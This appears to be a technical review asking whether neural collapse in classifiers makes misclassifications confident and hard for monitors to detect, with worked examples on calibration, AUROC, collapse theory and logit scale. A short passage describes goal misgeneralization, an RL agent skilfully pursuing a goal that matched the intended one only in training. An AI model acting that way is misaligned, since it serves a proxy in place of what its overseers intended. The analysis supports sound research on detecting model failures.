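# Does late-stage representation collapse make model errors confident and hard to detect?

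## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

Neural collapse is a pattern in which a neural network classifier's internal representations of each class shrink towards a single point as training continues long after the network labels all its training data correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). The pattern matters for safety because a wrong answer whose representation ended up at one of those points would be hard to tell from a right one. For example, a network trained to sort photographs into cars and trucks might label a photograph of a dog "truck" with 99.9% confidence. If the network's representation of the dog lies among its representations of the training trucks, a monitoring program that compares them will raise no alarm.

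Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use these same classes to explain how such an error can arise. Training rewarded the network only for telling cars from trucks, so it need not have learned any feature that distinguishes a dog from both. If an unaltered image of a dog happens to match trucks on the features the network did learn, the dog is classified as a truck. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unmodified photographs of things outside a standard network's list of classes and kept those that the network still classified with high confidence. Because they selected for these errors, the collection shows that confident errors on ordinary images exist, but not how common they are. Whether neural collapse causes such errors or makes them harder to detect remains an open question.

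### From input to confidence

A classifier network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first layer takes in the pixels. The last is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds, and the vector that reaches it is what this subject calls the *features* of the input, written $h$. Vectors from earlier in the chain are *intermediate features*. For each class $k$ the last layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and computes a raw score, the *logit*:

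$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The network's label is the class with the largest $p_k$, and its *confidence* is that largest value, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

For example, suppose a toy network has two features, with weights (1, 0) for "truck" and (−1, 0) for "car" and no constants. A photograph with features (3.5, 0) gets logits of 3.5 for truck and −3.5 for car. Their exponentials are about 33.1 and 0.03, so the network classifies the photograph as a truck with 99.9% confidence. It also classifies a photograph with features (0.1, 0) as a truck, but with 55% confidence.

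With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 2.2 gives 90% confidence, 4.6 gives 99%, and 6.9 gives 99.9%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of networks' high confidence in wrong answers to softmax's fast-growing exponential, because a small addition to a logit can change the probabilities substantially. Softmax also has to divide the full 100% between "car" and "truck", so it can't assign any probability to "neither", the correct answer for the dog.

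The toy network's last layer gives the second feature a weight of zero, so a photograph with features (3.5, 6) gets exactly the same logits as one with (3.5, 0), even if 6 is an unusual value. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of every detector that works from logits alone, because the logits carry only the part of the features that lines up with the classifier's weights. A detector that uses the features themselves could still pick up the 6.

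### Four claims inside one question

The suspicion that collapse makes errors confident and hard to detect contains four separate claims. They use one more term, the *class mean*, which is the average feature vector of a class's training examples.

1. Late in training, the features of the training examples shrink to their class means.
2. When the network gets a new input wrong, it does so with high confidence.
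3. The features of those errors lie close to a class mean.
4. No detector can separate the errors from correct answers.

A claim in the list can be true without the next one being true, as the toy network shows. Suppose its training has gone as far as it can, so that every training car sits exactly at (−3.5, 0) and every training truck exactly at (3.5, 0). A new photograph, of a pickup truck, has features at (−0.1, 0), and the network calls it a car with 55% confidence. The network makes this error with low confidence even though compression is complete, because training fixed only where the training photographs land. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) accordingly distinguishes collapse on training data from collapse on test data.

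High confidence does not require compression either. If someone multiplies all the weights in the last layer by 35, the model's confidence that the same pickup is a car rises to 99.9%, because the logits get larger without the features moving.

With the original weights and the pickup moved to (−3.5, 6), the network calls it a car with 99.9% confidence, the same as for a photograph at the car mean. But the pickup is 6 units from that mean, nearly the distance between the two class means. A confident error can therefore lie far from every class mean, and a monitor that measures distance from the nearest one would catch this error.

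If the pickup is at (−3.5, 0.3) instead, it is both. Whether anyone can detect it depends on how widely correctly labelled new cars scatter around their mean. An offset of 0.3 is unremarkable if they scatter by a whole unit, but it is thirty times the normal distance if they scatter by 0.01. A common monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from a class mean in units of the training features' spread, so the same offset gives a larger distance when the class is tighter. But if new cars scatter much more widely than training cars did, a monitor tuned to the training spread will flag many correct answers along with the pickup.

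Errors are hardest to detect when their features coincide with those of correct answers. No rule that uses only the features can then separate them. Li and colleagues point out that a rule that uses the logits cannot either, because the network computes the logits from the features. Researchers call it *feature collapse* when a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones, as with the dog. Neural collapse, by contrast, concerns training examples. Even when the features overlap completely, it is too strong to say that no detector can work, because intermediate features may still differ, a second network may have learned something the first did not, and a person looking at the photograph sees a dog. The fourth claim has a definite meaning only if it specifies what information the detector may use.

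Neural collapse is also different from "model collapse", which Xie and Hu (2026) define in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* as the decay of generative models trained repeatedly on model-generated data.

### Calibration and failure prediction

"Confident errors" can mean that the confidence numbers are too high, or that wrong answers get numbers as high as right ones. Researchers measure these two faults differently.

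*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the shortfall on $n$ predictions, they sort the predictions by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width. In each bin $B_m$ they take the difference between the share of correct answers, acc, and the average confidence, conf. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

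$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*Failure prediction* has a different aim, which *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) describes as a score that ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. A system can then keep its answer when the score is high and hand over to a person or a backup when it is low. The score may be the confidence or any other number, since only the ranking matters.

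The usual measure of a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Here the positive cases are correct answers and the negative ones are errors. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

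Suppose two networks label the same five photographs, and both get the first three right and the last two wrong.

| Photograph | Answer | Confidence, network A | Confidence, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Network A is badly calibrated. Its average confidence is 0.97 but it is right 60% of the time, so with ten bins its ECE is 0.37. Yet in all six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence, so the AUROC is 1. An operator who rejects every answer with confidence below 0.965 removes both errors and keeps every right answer. Network B has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding errors, because every pair is tied and its AUROC is 0.5.

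If network A's confidence on photograph 4 rises from 0.96 to 0.985, the ECE barely changes, from 0.37 to 0.375. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0.67, because the network is now more confident in this error than in two of its right answers. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that calibration compares averages and does not measure how far apart correct and wrong predictions are in confidence.

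This limits what temperature scaling, the common fix for overconfidence, can do. It divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. With two classes, it lowers every confidence without changing their ranking, so it could calibrate network A without making its errors easier or harder to find. With more classes the ranking can shift a little, but Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that this kind of recalibration rarely changes it. Showing that long training inflates confidence therefore does not yet show that it makes errors harder to detect.

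AUROC has its own weakness when used to compare networks, such as one that stopped training early and one that continued. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) note in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that each network is scored on how well its own mistakes can be detected, so different networks in effect face different tests. A change in training that adds some easily detected errors can raise the AUROC while making the network worse. They recommend averaging the error rate among accepted answers over all possible thresholds, because this measure also accounts for accuracy.

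Both kinds of test also apply to language models. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) asks the model for a confidence score along with its answer, then computes the ECE and the AUROC from those scores.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

The network got the pickup wrong even though the right answer, "truck", is on its list, whereas the list has no right answer for the dog. An input from a source unlike the training data is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and *OOD detection* means flagging such inputs whether or not the network's answer is wrong. AUROC can also measure OOD detection, by comparing unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones instead of errors with correct answers.

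Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with an imaginary classifier for apes and bears. An ape of a breed absent from the training data is unfamiliar, but the classifier may well label it correctly, leaving no failure to detect. A standard OOD test gives a detector credit for accepting a familiar-looking bear, even when the classifier has called it an ape. A detector can therefore score well on OOD detection and still predict failures poorly.

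The two tasks even have different ideal solutions. Zhu and colleagues set out both. If rejecting an input costs $c$ and a wrong answer costs 1, the best rule for failure prediction keeps an input $x$ when its most probable class has a true probability of at least $1 - c$. For OOD detection the best rule keeps $x$ when

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where the two densities say how common such an input is among familiar and unfamiliar data, and $\pi$ is the share of familiar inputs. Picture two classes as two bell curves side by side on a line. Errors gather in the overlap between the curves, where neither class is clearly more probable. Unfamiliar inputs can turn up there as well, but also beyond the outer edge of either curve, where one class is far more probable than the other and confidence is high.

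In that picture, misclassified inputs lie between the classes, and low confidence reveals them. But a trained network only estimates the true probabilities, so its errors may not stay between the classes. Neural collapse may move them out of the region where the classes overlap and into the clusters.

The suspicion extends to agents, systems that learn to act by earning reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines *goal misgeneralization* as an agent keeping its skills in a new environment but using them for a goal that matched the intended one only during training. For example, an agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of its training levels may run capably to that end when the coin is somewhere else.

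## What shrinks in the final layer, and how far

The first of the four claims, which has the most evidence, is that the features of the training examples shrink towards their class means late in training. The experiments that document this also show how much spread is left for a monitor to use.

### The four parts of neural collapse

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* divides the pattern into four parts, NC1 to NC4. All of them use the class means $\mu_k$ and the *global mean* $\mu_G$, the average of all the training features. Two covariance matrices, which record how much features vary and how they vary together, describe the spread. $\Sigma_W$ covers the spread of examples around their own class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ the spread of the $K$ class means around the global mean:

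$$\Sigma_W = \underset{k,i}{\mathrm{Ave}}\,(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu_G)(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th training example of class $k$.

NC1, variability collapse, means that $\Sigma_W$ goes to zero. The usual measure of it compares the two spreads:

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr)$$

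Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which here divides by the between-class spread in directions where the class means differ and ignores all other directions.

NC2 concerns where the class means go. Measured from the global mean, they all reach the same length, and every pair forms the same angle, as wide as possible. This arrangement is the simplex frame. Its angle follows from one fact, that the $K$ centred means add up to zero. If each has length 1 and each pair has cosine $c$, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)c$. Setting this to zero gives

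$$c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With two classes, the class means point in opposite directions. With ten, the cosine between any two means is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and with a thousand, the means are almost at right angles.

NC3 says that the last layer's weight vectors line up with the centred class means, so that $w_k = \alpha(\mu_k-\mu_G)$ for a single constant $\alpha$. NC4 says that the network's label is simply the class whose mean is nearest. This last part follows from the other two. The squared distance from a feature vector to a class mean is

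$$\|h-\mu_k\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\,(h-\mu_G)\cdot(\mu_k-\mu_G) + \|\mu_k-\mu_G\|^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the class, and the last is the same for every class because the means have equal lengths. So the class with the nearest mean has the largest dot product and, by NC3, the largest logit.

With three classes, the class means can be drawn in a plane. Suppose the global mean is at (0, 0), the truck mean at (1, 0), the car mean at (−0.5, 0.87) and the bus mean at (−0.5, −0.87). Any two class means are then 1.73 apart, at an angle of 120 degrees (cosine −1/2). A new photograph with features (0.9, 0.1) has dot products of 0.9 with truck, about −0.36 with car and about −0.54 with bus, so it is labelled "truck", the class with the largest dot product. The three classes divide the plane into equal wedges that extend outwards without limit. After complete collapse, the features of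 all the training trucks are at a single point in the truck wedge, but those of a new photograph can be anywhere in it.

If the training examples scatter around each mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 along both axes, the within-class variance is 0.01 in each direction. The between-class variance is 0.5 in each direction, so NC1 is (0.02 + 0.02)/3, or about 0.013. Reducing the scatter tenfold makes NC1 a hundred times smaller. The formula also implies that when the means form a simplex frame, the square root of NC1 is roughly the typical distance of a training example from its class mean, divided by the distance from that mean to the global mean.

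NC1 leaves out scatter in directions where the class means don't differ. In the two-class toy network, the means are at (−3.5, 0) and (3.5, 0), so they differ only along the first feature. If the training photographs scattered only along the second feature, with a variance of 1, NC1 would still be exactly zero because the pseudoinverse drops that direction. A simpler ratio, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, counts every direction and gives 0.08. This matters for detection because a low NC1 does not prove that the features have lost everything the classifier ignores.

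### What the 2020 experiments found

Papyan, Han and Donoho trained three kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard image datasets, using equal numbers of images per class. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes), STL-10 (larger photographs in 10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The researchers trained 480 networks at different learning rates and kept the one with the lowest test error at the end of training for each of the 21 combinations of network type and dataset.

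Training ran for 350 epochs (passes through the data), or 300 on ImageNet. The *terminal phase* began when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. The threshold was set below 100% because some of the datasets contain wrong labels that a network may never fit. Networks that reached it sooner spent longer in the terminal phase. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with a similar recipe reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 at about epoch 40, which would leave most of a 350-epoch run in the terminal phase.

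In all 21 combinations, NC1 fell during training and kept falling well into the terminal phase. The class means approached a simplex frame, and the weights aligned with them. On test images too, the network came to choose the class with the nearest training mean almost every time. A misclassified test image is therefore usually closer to the mean of a wrong class than to that of its own, but it may still be far from both.

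NC1 fell much further on some datasets than on others. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) puts the final ratio in these experiments at around 0.0001 for MNIST and above 1 for ImageNet. By the square-root rule, a typical MNIST training image ended up about 1% as far from its class mean as that mean was from the centre of all the data, so each class was close to a point. A typical ImageNet image was at least as far from its class mean as that mean was from the centre.

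With 1,000 classes, the classes can be well separated even at a ratio of 1. Suppose the class means form a simplex frame of radius 1 and each class scatters equally in all 999 directions that the means span. A ratio of 1 then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 in any one direction. These small deviations combine over 999 directions to a total distance of 1 from the class mean, but only one direction leads towards any particular neighbouring class. The boundary with that class is 0.71 away, or 22 standard deviations. A network can therefore fit its training data by a wide margin while the features within each class remain widely spread, and "the features collapse to a point" is a poor description of what happened on ImageNet.

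In the original experiments, test accuracy also improved during the terminal phase, rising by a median of 0.35 percentage points between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch. But results were mixed on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, where VGG gained about three points, from 47.3% to 50.1%, while ResNet lost one and DenseNet lost nearly three.

### Why training pulls the features together

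A network that labels every training example correctly still has a loss above zero, so training continues to change its weights. The standard explanation for where this leads is the *unconstrained features model*, which Mixon and colleagues proposed in 2020. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews its many versions. Tirer and colleagues start with the simplest one to solve, which uses squared error.

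The first step is to forget the network below the last layer. A large network can produce almost any features for its training examples, so the model treats each $h_{k,i}$ as a free list of numbers that training can set directly. The second step adds weight decay, a penalty on size that training recipes commonly include. In a real network it applies to the weights. The model applies it to the last layer's weights $W$ and, as a stand-in for all the earlier layers, to the features:

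$$\frac{1}{2Kn}\sum_{k,i}\|Wh_{k,i}-y_k\|^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2K}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2Kn}\sum_{k,i}\|h_{k,i}\|^2$$

Each class has $n$ examples, and $y_k$ is the target output, with a 1 for class $k$ and 0 for the rest. The constants $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ set the strength of the penalties.

The third step is to find the minimum. For a fixed $W$, each example's feature vector $h$ appears only in $\|Wh-y_k\|^2+\lambda_H\|h\|^2$, a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point. This function depends on the example only through its label, so every example of a class has the same best feature vector, which is the property called NC1.

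This argument depends on the penalty on the features. If $\lambda_H$ is zero, the features of two examples can differ in any direction that $W$ multiplies by zero without affecting the loss, as with the second feature of the toy network. If $\lambda_H$ is positive, any such difference increases the penalty without reducing the rest of the loss, so no such difference remains at the minimum. In this model, then, weight decay removes information that the classifier did not use but a detector could have used.

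It remains to place the class means. Tirer and Bruna proved in 2022 that at the minimum the features of different classes are at right angles, and each weight vector is parallel to the features of its own class. Let the weight vectors have length $a$ and the feature vectors length $b$. The whole loss then reduces to

$$\tfrac12(ab-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda_W}{2}a^2+\tfrac{\lambda_H}{2}b^2$$

For a given product $ab$, the two penalties are cheapest when they are equal, and together they then cost $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\,ab$. Minimising over the product gives

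$$ab = 1-\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}, \qquad b^2 = \bigl(1-\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\bigr)\sqrt{\lambda_W/\lambda_H}$$

With both penalties at 0.01, for example, the correct class gets a score of 0.99 and every other class gets 0. If $\lambda_W\lambda_H$ exceeds 1, setting all weights and features to zero minimizes the loss. Subtracting the global mean from $K$ perpendicular vectors of equal length produces a simplex frame, which completes the neural collapse pattern.

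The one-example argument also works for cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally use with softmax. In a related result that Kothapalli describes, replacing all the outputs of a class by their average never raises the cross-entropy loss. Without a penalty, however, this loss has no minimum for a network that already fits its data, because scaling up all the logits always lowers it further. Scaling them up also makes the network's predictions more confident.

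The model includes the labels but not the images, so it predicts the same collapse whether photographs have sensible or random labels. It also cannot represent a new input, because that input's features would come from the layers the model omits. It can explain why the features of training trucks converge, but not where those of a misclassified pickup will land. For this reason, Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, call it unsuitable for relating collapse to test error. They add that its training dynamics differ from those of a real network.

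Several recent proofs take the network's inputs into account. Wu and Mondelli showed that in a three-layer network with a very wide first layer, the features are close to NC1 wherever the loss is small and further training would barely change the network. They also showed that training reaches such points. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the lowest-loss solutions of these widely used architectures are nearly collapsed, and more nearly so with every added layer. Its experiments show the same trend with depth. The theorem also shows that the best solutions of a very deep network match those of an unconstrained features model, which answers much of the criticism that the model is too simple. But it doesn't prove that training finds these solutions, and it assumes classes of equal size.

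### Why real networks stop short

In practice the measures level off above zero. Tirer and colleagues explain this by giving the free features an anchor. They add a term to the loss that penalises distance from a fixed set of features $H_0$, which represents the output of an earlier layer:

$$\frac{\beta}{2Kn}\|H-H_0\|^2$$

A large $\beta$ means that the layers between $H_0$ and the final features $H$ can change little. They proved that the final features then have less within-class spread, relative to the spread between classes, than the features they started from. They also calculated how much of a small deviation from collapse survives. To a first approximation, each component of the deviation within a class is multiplied by a factor between 1 and

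$$1-\frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\lambda_H/\lambda_W}$$

With $\beta=100$ and equal penalties, the lower limit is 0.99, so the stage can remove at most 1% of any component. If the earlier features are far from collapse, the final ones will be only partly collapsed.

The formula also suggests that weight decay matters more in the feature layers than in the last layer, since a larger $\lambda_H$ shrinks the deviation faster. Tirer and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay doubled or removed, either in the last layer only or in all the others. Changing it in the feature layers affected the collapse measures more than changing it in the last layer, and removing it from the feature layers left the network further from collapse.

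The way an optimizer applies weight decay also turns out to matter. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In Adam, the decay is part of the gradient, which the rule then rescales for each weight. The widely used variant AdamW shrinks the weights directly in a separate step. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared six optimizers in about 3,900 training runs on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Weight decay was necessary for strong collapse within any realistic length of training, and AdamW did not produce the full pattern. These are their results for a nine-layer ResNet on FashionMNIST, including the basic method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

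| Optimizer | Final NC1 | Fall in NC1 since the start | Fall in NC2 measure | Fall in NC3 measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 99.3% | 63.0% | 75.1% |
| Adam | 0.04 | 99.5% | 63.9% | 79.5% |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 97.2% | 32.4% | 45.2% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW fails to reach neural collapse. Their proof uses a new quantity, the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, which must go to zero if the weights form a simplex frame. In a simplified relative of AdamW, it settles at a positive value. The proof therefore concerns the symmetric arrangement of NC2 and NC3. The shrinkage itself still largely occurs with AdamW. The AdamW network keeps about five times as much relative spread as the Adam one, but it has still lost 97% of what it began with. Shrinkage matters most for the question of hidden errors, so the result weakens the first claim without overturning it. Even the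 SGD network has not shrunk each class to a point, since by the square-root rule an NC1 of 0.05 leaves a typical training image about a quarter of the way out from its class mean.

### Collapse in earlier layers

Classes draw together gradually across the layers, so a detector may not avoid the shrinkage simply by reading an intermediate layer. Tirer and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 one layer at a time, freezing each layer before adding the next, up to ten hidden layers. NC1 fell as they added layers. Their proof was the first to explain such a decrease with depth, which others had only observed.

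Two papers from November 2026 also indicate that collapse extends below the final features and is uneven. *Flat oceans* (2026) reports that features became concentrated during training in all three families of nonlinear network it examined, to a degree that depended on the layer and on the nonlinear function between layers. A purely linear control showed nothing comparable. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites earlier findings of a weaker collapse in intermediate layers. For each class and layer, it constructs a "connectome", a map of connections between units modelled on those that neuroscientists derive from brain scans. As the final features of a class collapsed, its connectomes grew more variable. Two photographs can therefore produce different patterns of activity in earlier layers but nearly the same final features. This means the final layer's collapse does not imply that all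 the layers have become uniform, though it does not show whether such differences separate errors from correct answers.

### Conditions that weaken it

More training data can prevent collapse in a two-layer network. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) derives the conditions under which such a network's best solution is fully collapsed. For each class, the first layer must find a direction in the raw input along which every example of that class has exactly the same value and every other example has a value of zero or less. With $n$ examples per class and $d$ input values, this imposes $n$ equations on $d$ unknowns. If $n$ exceeds $d$, the equations generally have no solution, however wide the network is. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and each class has 5,000 training images, so a two-layer network could not collapse them except by coincidence. When $n$ does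 not exceed $d$, the outcome can depend on noise, and tightly clustered classes collapse more easily. Adding a third layer removes the obstacle if the first layer is wide enough. Hong and Ling penalise the features directly instead of the weights, so their exact conditions may not carry over to ordinary weight decay.

Real networks are much deeper, but large and varied datasets still leave more spread. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* notes that the 2020 ImageNet networks kept their wide spread although they were trained on only 600 images per class, roughly half of the full set.

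The experiments described here all used many passes over the training data. A network that sees each example only once never returns to data it has already fitted, so these experiments give little reason to assume that it collapses to the same degree.

Unequal class sizes distort this pattern. When a class falls below a critical share of the training data, its features shrink towards the origin instead of towards a well-separated mean of their own, which is called minority collapse. At the origin the logits equal the constants $b_k$, so they carry no information about the input. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) describes this effect in networks that learn one set of classes after another. Without stored examples, the old classes disappear from the training data and become extreme minorities. Replaying a small store of old examples, with each task equally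 represented in every batch, restored the simplex frame. The experiments show that neural collapse also occurs in networks trained on a sequence of tasks, but only for data still used in training.

The means of $K$ classes can form a simplex frame only if the layer has at least $K-1$ dimensions, and Tirer and Bruna's theorem assumes at least as many features as classes. A layer with 2,048 features has enough dimensions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A model with 4,000 features and 50,000 possible outputs cannot form a simplex frame, although the examples of each class could still move closer together.

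### What remains inside a collapsed cluster

The spread that survives could be noise, in which case it would be useless to a monitor. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five coarse labels until it had fitted them. The labels did not reward the network for distinguishing airplanes from dogs.

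The network collapsed as expected by the standard measures, into five clusters in a simplex frame. Inside each cluster, however, images of the same original class lay closer together than images of different classes. To find out how much information this held, Yang and colleagues tried to recover the ten classes without using their labels. They compressed each cluster's features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours together, and used a clustering algorithm to split the result into two groups, which gave every training image one of ten reconstructed labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the original features to predict those labels and tested it on the CIFAR-10 test images, matching groups to class names in whichever way worked best.

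It got more than 93% of the test images right, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The five-label network had kept nearly all the information needed to tell the hidden classes apart, in variation that barely affects the collapse measures. Even after 1,000 epochs of training, the two groups were still visible inside the cluster that Yang and colleagues plotted.

The order in which the clusters formed suggests that the structure comes from the look of the images. The features formed ten clusters early in training, and training on the labels pulled these into five only later. Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, splitting each class at random to make 20 labels. The features again formed ten clusters first, and traces of those ten remained at the end. They also proved that clusters with the same label stay distinct in a small network trained on four artificial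 clusters with two labels.

An NC1 close to zero is poor evidence that the features have become useless for detection, because detection depends on the difference between two kinds of input relative to the scatter within each kind, and both can shrink together. A monitor that uses the Mahalanobis distance can in principle detect these smaller differences.

The fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate, the weight decay and how different the merged classes were. Yang and colleagues also trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which put similar things together. Buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from bicycles and motorcycles, but bicycles and motorcycles overlapped with each other, as did crabs and lobsters. The information was thus least reliable for telling apart things that look alike, where a classifier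 is also most likely to make mistakes. In addition, the five-label experiment included thousands of dog images in its training data, from which the network could form a group. A network trained only on cars and trucks has no dog images from which to form one.

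## Why confidence keeps rising after the training data are fitted

Even after a network labels all its training data correctly, larger logits still lower its cross-entropy loss. The loss on one example is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This loss is zero only when $p_y = 1$, a value softmax approaches but never outputs. The growing logits also raise the network's confidence in its errors, even if the features of the misclassified inputs move no closer to a class mean.

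### How the logit scale sets confidence

Take a fully collapsed network with $K$ classes, whose centred class means form a simplex frame. As before, the weight vectors have length $a$ and the centred class means have length $b$. The product $s = ab$ is the *logit scale*. Any two different directions in the frame have a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, so an input with features exactly at a class mean gets a logit of $s$ for that class and $-s/(K-1)$ for each of the others. (Any constant that all the logits share cancels in the softmax.) The gap is $sK/(K-1)$, which gives a confidence of

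$$p = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\left(-\frac{sK}{K-1}\right)}$$

With ten classes, this is 0.25 at $s=1$, 0.966 at $s=5$ and 0.9999 at $s=10$.

Now take a test image that the network gets wrong, with features 60% of the way from the mean of its true class to the mean of a wrong one. Its logit is $s(0.6-0.4/9)$, or about $0.556s$, for the wrong class and $s(0.4-0.6/9)$, or about $0.333s$, for the true class. Each of the other eight classes gets $-0.111s$. The confidence in the wrong class is then

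$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-0.222s)+8\exp(-0.667s)}$$

| Logit scale $s$ | Confidence at a class mean | Confidence in the wrong class | Loss on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.966 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.89 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ | 0.988 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 1 − 3×10⁻¹⁴ | 0.999 | 6.7 |

The error is in the same relative position in every row, closer to the boundary than to the wrong class mean. A monitor that measures distance relative to the spacing of the classes would therefore give it the same score in every row. NC1 is a ratio, so lengthening all the features doesn't change it either. The error remains less confident than an answer at a class mean, but at $s=30$ a threshold that separates the two has to be above 0.999.

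*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) makes a similar separation for networks in general. It splits the logit vector into a length and a direction, and only the direction determines the predicted label.

Weight decay stops this growth. In the unconstrained features model, the penalties on weights and features together cost at least $cs$, where $c=\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$. Adding $cs$ to the loss at a class mean and setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

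$$1-p = c\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

With ten classes and both penalties at 0.01, confidence on the training examples stops rising at 99.1%, where $s$ is about 6.2. Confidence on the misclassified image is then 0.73. With both penalties at 0.0001, $s$ reaches about 10.4 and confidence on the image rises to 0.90.

Weight decay pulls the training features together but also holds confidence down, so a strongly collapsed network need not be overconfident. Guo and colleagues found the effect on confidence in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy.

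### Gradient descent without a penalty

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow when nothing holds them back. They studied a linear classifier with two classes and *separable* training data, meaning that some linear rule labels every example correctly. After $t$ steps of gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the weights are

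$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution, the rule that leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets.

The logarithm comes from the tail of the loss. Suppose there is one training example, and $u = w \cdot x$ measures how far it is on the correct side of the decision boundary. For large $u$, the loss and the size of its slope are both close to $e^{-u}$. Gradient descent then increases $u$ at a rate proportional to $e^{-u}$, so $e^u$ grows in proportion to training time $t$. As a result, $u$ grows like $\log t$ and the training loss falls like $1/t$.

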